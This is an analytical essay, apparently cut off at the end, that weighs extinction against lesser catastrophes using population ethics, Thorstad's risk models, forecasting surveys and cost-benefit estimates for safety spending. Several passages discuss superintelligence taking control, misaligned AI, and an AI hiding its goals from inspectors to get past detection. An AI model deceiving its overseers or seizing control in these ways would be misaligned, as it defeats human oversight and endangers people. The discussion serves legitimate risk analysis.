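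But many choices affect who will be born. Suppose a country chooses a risky energy policy that causes a disaster centuries later. The policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Eventually, no one alive would have existed under a safer policy. If the disaster's victims had lives worth living until then, the policy was not worse for any of them. Most people still think the choice was wrong, and a strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining why.

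Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who was certain to live in agony, even though that child doesn't exist yet. If a possible person's suffering is a reason not to create them, we need to explain why their happiness wouldn't be a reason to create them. Antinatalists accept this imbalance and, according to Roberts, hold that people ought to choose extinction even if future people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. When younger, Ord sometimes took comfort in the idea that extinction might not be bad. The New York Review of Books quotes this admission and finds the argument that later changed Ord's mind incomplete.

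If every possible life counts equally, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, because it would contain more total happiness. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and admitted that he had not found a theory that both avoided it and explained what was wrong with the risky energy policy. Both sides have to accept something most people find hard to believe, so neither can consider the question settled.

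A compromise is to give possible people some weight, but less than people who exist or will exist anyway. Even if a life that never begins counts for only a thousandth as much as a death, losing the eight trillion lives in the modest estimate would count for as much as the deaths of everyone now alive. A separate dispute is whether such large numbers should dominate a decision when the probabilities are tiny.

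### Whether later lives should count for less

Economists often discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come. In the modest estimate, ten million lives begin each year for the next 800,000 years. If lives were discounted at 1% a year, all of those future lives would count for about as much as one billion lives today. Killing everyone now alive would then be a greater loss than losing them all.

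It makes sense to discount future money, because money can earn interest and richer descendants may need an extra dollar less than people do today. But neither reason applies to a death, which is just as bad for the person who dies in 4026 as for someone who dies now. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would count as much as about 440 million deaths 2,000 years from now. The technician who neglected the tank could also claim that most of the harm doesn't count, since each death two centuries later would count only about a seventh as much as a death today.

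According to Australian Book Review, Ord would discount the interests of future people only for uncertainty about whether they will exist. The rule is reasonable but has large consequences if humanity faces a serious risk of extinction every century.

### How continuing risk shrinks the future

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model to show how large the effect could be. Suppose each century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. If r is 20%, the chance of surviving the first century is 80%, the chance of surviving two is 64%, and the chance of surviving three is 51%. Adding up these chances for all future centuries gives the expected number that people will survive, and multiplying by v gives the expected value of the future:

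V = v × (1 − r)/r

| Risk of extinction in each century | Expected number of centuries | Expected lives, at one billion per century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 billion |
| 2% | 49 | 49 billion |
| 0.1% | 999 | About 1 trillion |

With a risk of 20%, the expected future contains about four billion lives, fewer than the present population. Killing the last 1% would then cause 80 million deaths and prevent those four billion lives, a smaller total loss than the 7.92 billion deaths in the 99% war. Parfit's judgement would be wrong even for someone who counts every possible life equally. If eight billion people lived in each century, the expected future would contain 32 billion lives and Parfit would be right again, but killing the last 1% would be about four times as bad as the 99% war, instead of a thousand times.

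The model also limits the value of preventing extinction. Halving this century's risk raises the expected future from 4 centuries to 4.5 if the risk starts at 20%, and from 49 to 49.5 if it starts at 2%. The gain is half a century in both cases because people who survive this century still face the original risk in every later one. In this model, someone who thinks the risk is very high therefore has no more reason to halve it than someone who thinks it is low.

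Thorstad (2023) later argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of the value of reducing risk often ignore this background risk. For example, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach Bostrom's 10^16 lives. To have even a 50% chance of surviving that long, it would need to keep the average risk to about 1 in 14 million per century.

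The risk of extinction may fall, however, if humanity is passing through a dangerous period after which better institutions and technology will make it much safer. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and considers it the most plausible way to defend the claim that preventing extinction is enormously valuable. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century from then on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would then add about 16 centuries of human life in expectation. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same cut would add only a tenth of a century.

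This reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later period is very safe. If the danger lasted ten centuries instead of two, the cut would be worth less than three centuries. Thorstad doubts that either condition will hold. An online *Summary* of the argument gives the example of settling other planets, which would protect people from some disasters but probably not from bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

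Even so, the hypothesis can matter without being likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger will end after two centuries, as in the example, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. The same cut in risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries on average, 17 times its value under constant risk. Most of this extra value remains unless Thorstad's argument makes safety very improbable, not just unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving a billion years either very high or very low.

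Parfit's argument supports at most a conditional claim, that extinction is vastly worse than any other catastrophe if humanity would otherwise have had a good chance of a long and safe future. People who warn that extinction is likely this century can therefore rely on the argument only if they have some reason to think extinction would become much less likely later.

### Counting only people now alive

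Someone who rejects all these claims about future lives still has a strong reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill about eight billion people. That is eight times the highest toll suggested for an escaped modified virus, and over a thousand times the seven million deaths that would result if a worldwide blackout killed people at the same rate as Puerto Rico's.

But extinction would no longer be uniquely bad. A disease that killed 99% of people would be 99% as bad. Probability would also matter as much as it does for any other danger, so this person should work as hard to prevent an 8% chance of a disease that kills a billion people as a 1% chance of extinction, other things being equal. The manner of extinction would matter too. If everyone became sterile and lived out a normal lifespan, humanity would end without any early deaths, which on this view are the main harm of a violent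 extinction. People would still suffer from the loss of the children they had hoped for and from growing old in a society with no young workers.

Most people care about what happens after they die. Parents want their grandchildren to have good lives, and scientists hope that others will finish their work. These attachments give living people a reason to care about the next few generations, though probably not about the next 800,000 years.

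### Survival without control

Bostrom considers existential catastrophes that leave survivors, such as permanent stagnation or an irreparably flawed civilisation, comparably serious to extinction. Suppose a superintelligence took control but let a population of a billion live comfortably on Earth for as long as the planet stayed habitable. Nobody would have to die early, and all 10^16 lives in Bostrom's conservative estimate could still be lived. But people would lose the chance of a larger future in space and the power to decide how to live.

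How bad this would be depends on what one values. It would not be a catastrophe to someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive. A utilitarian might regard it as a good outcome on the conservative estimate and a terrible one on the larger estimates. Someone who values self-government and moral progress could think it a profound loss even if people were comfortable. Loss of control therefore does not automatically have the same value as extinction, and anyone who treats the two as equal has to say which of these losses they are counting.

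If AI did cause extinction, the severity of the loss would also depend on what replaced humanity. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *The Precipice*, Ord allows that digital beings might be humanity's rightful heirs if they could fulfil its potential. An AI system that felt nothing and made only paperclips would not qualify. A disease that killed everyone would leave no heirs unless another intelligent species evolved, which Bostrom considers far from certain.

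### Collapse followed by recovery

Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors of the 99% war being able to rebuild. If the 80 million survivors grew in number by 1% a year, there would be eight billion people again in about 460 years. On the modest estimate, even 1,000 lost years would be only about a tenth of a percent of the human future.

Recovery isn't certain, though, and even a small chance of failure greatly changes the comparison. Suppose the survivors have a 10% chance of never rebuilding. The 99% war then causes 7.92 billion deaths and the loss of, on average, 800 billion future lives. Killing the survivors still causes a larger loss, but only about nine times as large instead of 1,000 times. If the chance of recovery were below about 50%, the 99% war would account for most of the loss.

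Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward*, thinks people would probably rebuild after such a war. Bostrom also expects recovery from most collapses, and asks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain what would prevent recovery. Ord points out that the Black Death did not end European civilisation. But no society has lost 99% of its people and then recovered without outsiders, so the evidence that people would recover from a collapse on that scale is weak.

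Whether survivors could rebuild also depends on what caused the collapse. A disease would leave buildings, tools and libraries intact, and survivors who were immune could start using them again. A superintelligence that had killed 99% of people might still be there, with its own uses for the land and power stations, and could stop the remaining 80 million people from rebuilding.

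## How likely each catastrophe is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Even if extinction would be far worse than any other catastrophe, anyone deciding which danger to work on also needs to know how likely each one is. The most ambitious comparison so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 specialists in various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants wrote down their reasons, debated them in teams and could win money for persuading others, but few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

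In a forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Hadshar gives the tournament's figures for AI, and Bridget Williams gives those for disease. The table includes these figures and other estimates, several of which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected in September 2026. Estimates from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest because AI has improved so much since then.

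| Date | Who gave the estimate | What counts | By when | AI | Disease or weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (historical) | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 3.3% (engineered disease) |
| 2022 (historical) | Tournament specialists | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 12% | – |
| 2022 (historical) | Tournament specialists | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 1% (any disease) |
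| 2022 (historical) | Tournament superforecasters | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% (engineered disease) |
| 2022 (historical) | Tournament superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% (engineered disease) |
| 2023 (historical) | 2,778 AI researchers | An "extremely bad" outcome, if human-level AI exists | No date | 5% | – |
| Late 2025 | Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | About 17% (misalignment) | 21% (weapons and cyberattacks that use AI) |
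| May–June 2026 | AI experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | – |
| 2026 | Irving | Smarter-than-human AI kills everyone | No date | About 50% | – |
| Reported 2026 | Dario Amodei | A catastrophic outcome | No date | 10–25% | – |
| Reported 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | "Doom" | No date | 10–20% | – |
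| Reported 2026 | Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | No date | 99.99% | – |

The group figures are medians, except for those from late 2025, which are averages and so give more weight to very high answers. None of these sources gives a separate probability that a cyberattack would kill a tenth of humanity.

### Comparing the estimates

The forecasts allow a rough test of the claim that disease, unlike superintelligence, has a stopping point. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 2.13% and the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, which implies that about one such catastrophe in six would go on to kill nearly everyone. The same calculation gives one in 80 for engineered disease and one in 54 for nuclear war. The specialists' figures for AI imply one in four. These ratios are approximate, because medians from different questions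 may not describe any one person's opinion. But even forecasters who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely considered it much more likely than an engineered disease to end in extinction.

Ord, the specialists and the superforecasters all ranked AI above disease as a cause of extinction or existential catastrophe. Ord and the specialists put the risk from AI at about three times the risk from disease, while the superforecasters put it at 38 times the risk from engineered disease. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters gave nuclear war the highest probability, at 4%.

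The groups' agreement about the ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had read many of the same arguments. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers also gave participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. About half of the specialists dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

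The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical work. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, the forecast chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that total risk to AI, compared with about 30% under slow progress.

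These shares depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so bound up with other dangers that it would be involved in almost every future catastrophe. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to attributing risks to AI in this way. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus, the direct hazard would be the virus, and someone might eventually have designed it without AI. Controlling AI would then only delay the danger. A delay could still save many lives if researchers used the time to develop vaccines, but attributing the whole risk to AI exaggerates what controls on AI alone could achieve.

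The AI researchers' 5% figure comes from a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a prediction market page, reproduces the question. Researchers had to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers therefore leave out the chance that nobody ever builds such a system. The 5% may also include disasters with survivors, such as a permanent dictatorship.

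Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Axios notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others. Gowers says that in some circles a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone within five years is not an extreme estimate. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, which is 300,000 times lower. Hinton, whose own estimate is in the table, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

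### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers in between. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. The researchers published the results in June 2026.

The study covered 24 risks from AI, ranging from biased decisions to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they claimed expertise in. For example, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in misalignment. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming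 that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with safeguards, all 24 had at least a 5% chance. Environmental harm had a 12% chance, the same as weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment had an 11% chance.

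These figures are so high partly because the top level of harm starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a bad epidemic and human extinction both count as catastrophes. Suppose two risks each have a 20% chance of reaching this level. If they did, the first would kill two million people, while the second would have a 90% chance of killing two million and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is 400,000 deaths for the first and about 160 million for the second, but both would get the same score in the study. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether loss of control is more likely than other dangers to kill everyone.

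The category of weapons and cyberattacks combines biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and malicious software, so the 21% can't be split between disease and cyberattack. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with both other categories in the table, because it covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. The three figures add up to about 60%, but that total counts some disasters two or three times.

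The results do not establish which of the three risks is largest, either. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 28%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half of a group says 2% and the other half says 32%, the average is 17%, even though no one gave an estimate near that figure. In their written comments, some experts called misalignment implausible with current systems, while others thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic".

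The experts may also have been more worried than most of their colleagues. Some nominated themselves, and people may choose to specialise in a danger because it alarms them. The drop in risk with safeguards is also hard to interpret, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague and the experts may have had very different policies in mind.

### Building an estimate from parts

Instead of guessing the probability of catastrophe directly, a forecaster can divide the question into parts and estimate each one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive:

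1. Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
4. People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability that they all fail is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of failing whatever happens to the others, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. This result is very sensitive to the inputs, since raising each chance of failure to 60% roughly doubles it to 13%, and raising each to 80% gives 41%.

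The 6% depends on the assumption that the failures are independent, but some of them might share a cause. Fierce competition between countries would make a ban less likely and leave developers less time to work on AI's goals and on ways to detect dangerous systems. An AI system good at deception could also make its goals look harmless and hide from inspectors. On the other hand, rapid progress might frighten governments into a ban they would not otherwise have considered.

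| Assumption | Scientific obstacles fail | Ban fails | Safe goals fail | Detection fails | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Failures share causes | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 25% |
| Rapid progress makes a ban more likely | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 4% |

These numbers are invented, and each percentage after the first assumes that the earlier protections have failed. In all three rows, each protection considered by itself could still have a 50% chance of failing. If the four always failed together, the chance of all four failing would also be 50%. Two people could therefore agree on how reliable each protection is and still reach very different estimates of the chance that all four fail.

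The list may also leave out some ways to survive. For example, several powerful AI systems might keep each other in check. Adding a fifth protection with a 50% chance of failing would halve the first result to 3%. Grossi (2025) presents *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, as a reminder of the philosophical limits of "linear" models of risk. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues explain that they are considering failures over thousands of years, so their method does not produce an estimate comparable with forecasts for 2100.

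Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe, rather than the probabilities that each protection fails. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's figures, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that advanced AI systems able to plan ahead would be possible and affordable to build by 2070, 80% that people would have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 65% that some would then seek power in harmful ways. Multiplying these four figures gives about 14%, and Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%. This method will tend to underestimate the risk if it misses some routes to catastrophe, while survival stories will tend to overestimate it if they miss some routes to safety.

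#### Splitting AI catastrophe by cause

A 2023 model estimated how much of the danger from AI comes from loss of control, assuming that people would build AI of roughly human ability by 2070. It used forecasts from the website Metaculus, which gave a 38% chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if that happened. Multiplying these gives a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe. If such a catastrophe could happen only if human-level AI arrived by 2070, dividing by the 65% chance of that arrival gives about a 26% chance of catastrophe in the scenario the model assumed.

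The model then divided the 26% among scenarios according to how intense competition was, how quickly AI improved, whether one system dominated and whether it was misaligned.

| Type of AI catastrophe | Permanent | Recoverable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Other causes, such as AI-assisted pandemics or nuclear war | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |

Loss of control accounts for about a third of AI catastrophes but nearly half of the permanent ones. An estimated 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes are permanent, compared with 35% of other AI catastrophes. If these estimates are right, a programme that prevented only loss of control would leave about half of the existential risk from AI in place. But the precise figures come from multiplying personal judgements about each scenario, so they are better evidence that misuse deserves attention than that the two dangers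 are equally large.

### What history can support

Forecasters can start an estimate for disease from the historical record. The tournament teams whose reasoning Bridget Williams describes most often put the historical annual chance of an epidemic that kills more than 1% of the world's population within five years at about 0.3% to 0.35%. If that rate continued, the chance of such an epidemic by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. The teams discussed how travel and closer contact with wildlife might raise the figure, while vaccines, antibiotics and better general health might lower it. Most forecasters' final estimates were below the historical rate.

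Loss of control of a superintelligence has no such record, so the teams had no agreed starting figure to adjust. They instead argued about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have the means and a motive to kill people, and whether people would give it control of critical systems.

The historical record is much less helpful for estimating the risks of engineered diseases and of extinction. Most forecasters counted no past uses of biological weapons by non-state groups, or on a very large scale by states, so the historical rate was zero. The median biological specialist thought extinction from disease 84 times as likely as the median superforecaster did, while the two groups' estimates for extinction from AI differed only by a factor of eight. The biological group had just seven members, so the first ratio could easily be misleading. The organisers also kept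 the question out of the main tournament because they feared that written arguments might give someone dangerous ideas, so participants could not test each other's reasoning. Even so, forecasters clearly still disagree about how likely a disease is to kill everyone, despite the long history of epidemics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 short-term questions from the tournament that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists had given 8.6%.

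This result does not clearly favour the specialists' higher estimates of risk. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and the more accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. A forecaster who misjudges how fast AI will improve may also still be right about whether it will kill people.

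In a survey after the tournament, participants gave forecasts on the assumption that AI able to fully replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The specialists' median rose from 2% to 6%. Faster progress is therefore a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates, but it does not explain most of their disagreement with the specialists, which concerns what very capable AI would do.

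The organisers also tried to identify good forecasters without waiting until 2100, by rewarding people who accurately predicted the other participants' answers. The specialists who did this best put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, far below the 3% for specialists as a whole. However, there were only five of them, and skill at predicting other people's answers may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

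### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Small changes in wording can greatly alter estimates of rare events. In a public survey connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said the size of the effect surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller for specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about these questions, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

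Even professional forecasters can misreport what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its expert panel, after criticism from readers, because the announcement had presented answers about what a panel would later conclude as if they were ordinary probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that, besides the lack of past cases, there is no well-tested theory from which to calculate the probability. That leaves only personal judgement, and they argue that putting a number on it makes it look more reliable than it is.

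They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions proves skill at forecasting rare events. One common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance receives a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance receives almost none. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but the gap in their scores is too small to notice among the errors on other questions.

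Their last objection is political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and an expert's intuition is not such a reason, even if it later proves right. This is a strong argument against presenting a figure such as 10% as the scientific basis for a law.

The usual reply is that a government must still decide what to do, even if it refuses to estimate the probability. Suppose a $10 billion safety measure would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.02%. An official who rejects the measure because the probability is unknown makes the same choice as someone confident that it is below 0.02%. Stating the threshold at least lets other people challenge it.

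On these assumptions, rough estimates are good enough to justify the $10 billion measure, because every estimate in the table for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is at least 40 times the threshold. If the measure cost $3 trillion, the threshold would be 6%. The tournament's superforecasters would reject the measure at that cost and the tournament's specialists would support it, and no available evidence could show which group was right. The assumption that the measure would halve the risk is also a guess, and such guesses often have less evidence behind them than the probability estimates do.

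## How much a small probability of extinction should weigh

Once people have a rough probability for a catastrophe, they still have to decide how much to pay for a precaution against it. Suppose the catastrophe has a probability p and would cause a loss L, so the expected loss is p × L. A precaution that costs C and lowers the probability by d leaves an expected loss of (p − d) × L, which makes the total burden C + (p − d) × L. That is less than p × L whenever:

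C < d × L

This break-even rule doesn't depend on the original probability of extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and someone who puts it at 1% should pay the same for a precaution that they both expect to lower it by 0.1 percentage points. But the original probability may affect how large a reduction they expect. A safety programme that removes a tenth of any risk would lower a 50% risk by 5 percentage points and a 1% risk by only 0.1. The original probability also limits the possible reduction, because no precaution can lower a 0.01% risk by 0.1 percentage points.

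### When a smaller danger comes first

In Gowers's example from October 2026, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. The same cut in the probability of a smaller catastrophe saves far fewer:

| Danger | Deaths if it happens | Expected lives saved by a cut of 0.1 percentage points | Cut needed to save eight million lives |
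|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8 billion | 8 million | 0.1 percentage points |
| Disease | 10 million | 10,000 | 80 percentage points |
| Cyberattack | 100,000 | 100 | Impossible |

A precaution against the disease saves more lives than one against extinction only if it lowers the probability by more than 800 times as much. For the cyberattack, the ratio is 80,000. These ratios look forbidding, but a likely danger leaves room for large cuts, and people often know how to make them. Costs also differ. In the following comparison, all the cuts and costs are invented:

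| Precaution against | Cut in probability | Expected lives saved | Cost | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $100 billion | $1.25 million |
| Disease | 10 percentage points | 1 million | $20 billion | $20,000 |
| Cyberattack | 20 percentage points | 20,000 | $1 billion | $50,000 |

The precaution against the disease saves the most lives, at the lowest cost per life. The one against the cyberattack saves the fewest, but it costs less per life than the one against extinction, so a government with a limited budget should fund it before the extinction precaution. If the $100 billion lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.001, the cost per life would fall to $12,500 and the extinction precaution would rank first. The ranking therefore depends on how much each precaution lowers the probability of a catastrophe,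 which is especially hard to measure for one that has never occurred.

A government that values a life at about $10 million, as American agencies do, should pay for all three. The ranking matters only if the government can't afford them all.

### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and start from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times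 the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit in four steps:

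1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and officials discount it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

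About 80% of this benefit would go to Americans already alive, and their share, $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley say these assumptions are deliberately harsh. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

The result depends heavily on how much the package reduces the risk of catastrophe, and they offer little evidence for their estimate. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. On their harsh assumptions, the package stops paying for itself if the reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points. A reader who finds one in a thousand plausible might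 find one in two thousand just as plausible, and at that level the package would no longer pay for itself.

Biological measures also account for about $300 billion of the package's $320 billion in itemised costs, while AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. The biological spending has a firmer justification because it doesn't depend on predicting anything unprecedented. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost annually. The risk of another such pandemic, which is a smaller but likelier danger than extinction, justifies the spending by itself, and any protection against extinction would come at no extra cost.

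The AI part needs a much smaller effect to break even. At a cost of $10 billion, it would only have to lower the risk by about 1 in 65,000 under the harsh assumptions. Research that produced no useful safeguards would not meet even this modest requirement, however great the danger was.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of future lives because they think an argument built on it "overshoots", committing governments to extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that accepted it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley believe that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much anyway. On the harsh assumptions, a $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive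 for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost.

### Jones's estimate for AI

The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger figures in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He takes the development of AI for granted and asks what share of national income Americans should spend on making it safer. He motivates the question with a comparison to COVID-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output, mostly through reduced economic activity, in the face of a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the average American produces in a year.

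Jones's main scenario assumes that people care only about their own lives and that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, with the danger coming once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that Americans should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also gave weight to one future generation as large as the present one, they should spend 29.5%.

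Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. For example, the extinction risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. One percent of American output is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

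Jones's main result fails the break-even rule. Output per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to come from the units in the March 2025 draft. One unit of income stands for ten years of output when Jones calculates how much the spending reduces risk, but for one year when he calculates the value of a life.

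With consistent units, even the first dollar spent in the main scenario would return only about 40 cents, so the best level of spending would be zero. Safety spending could still be worthwhile, because the first dollar would pay for itself if the extinction risk were about 2.5% instead of 1%, or if money bought two and a half times as much safety. Shulman and Thornley assume that it buys over 20 times as much as in the main scenario, since they expect $400 billion to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Neither paper has data on what a billion dollars of AI safety work achieves, though the comparison depends on that number more than on any other.

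In Jones's model, optimal spending is zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other inputs are at their main values, even before any correction of the units. The model therefore does not support a claim as broad as the one he made to Gilson, that people should act because the risk is "there and not zero".

The answer also depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People for whom extra income keeps much of its value would accept a 33% risk of extinction to get that growth. Those for whom it loses value faster would accept at most 2%, because they already live well and value staying alive more than extra income. But they would accept a risk of about 25% if the AI also halved the death rate from other causes.

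### The dismal theorem

A similar assumption about the value of income can make the worst outcomes dominate an entire calculation. The best-known demonstration is the "dismal theorem" in Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Weitzman asks how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. That unit would be worth little if people are rich then and a great deal if they are poor.

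The argument has four steps:

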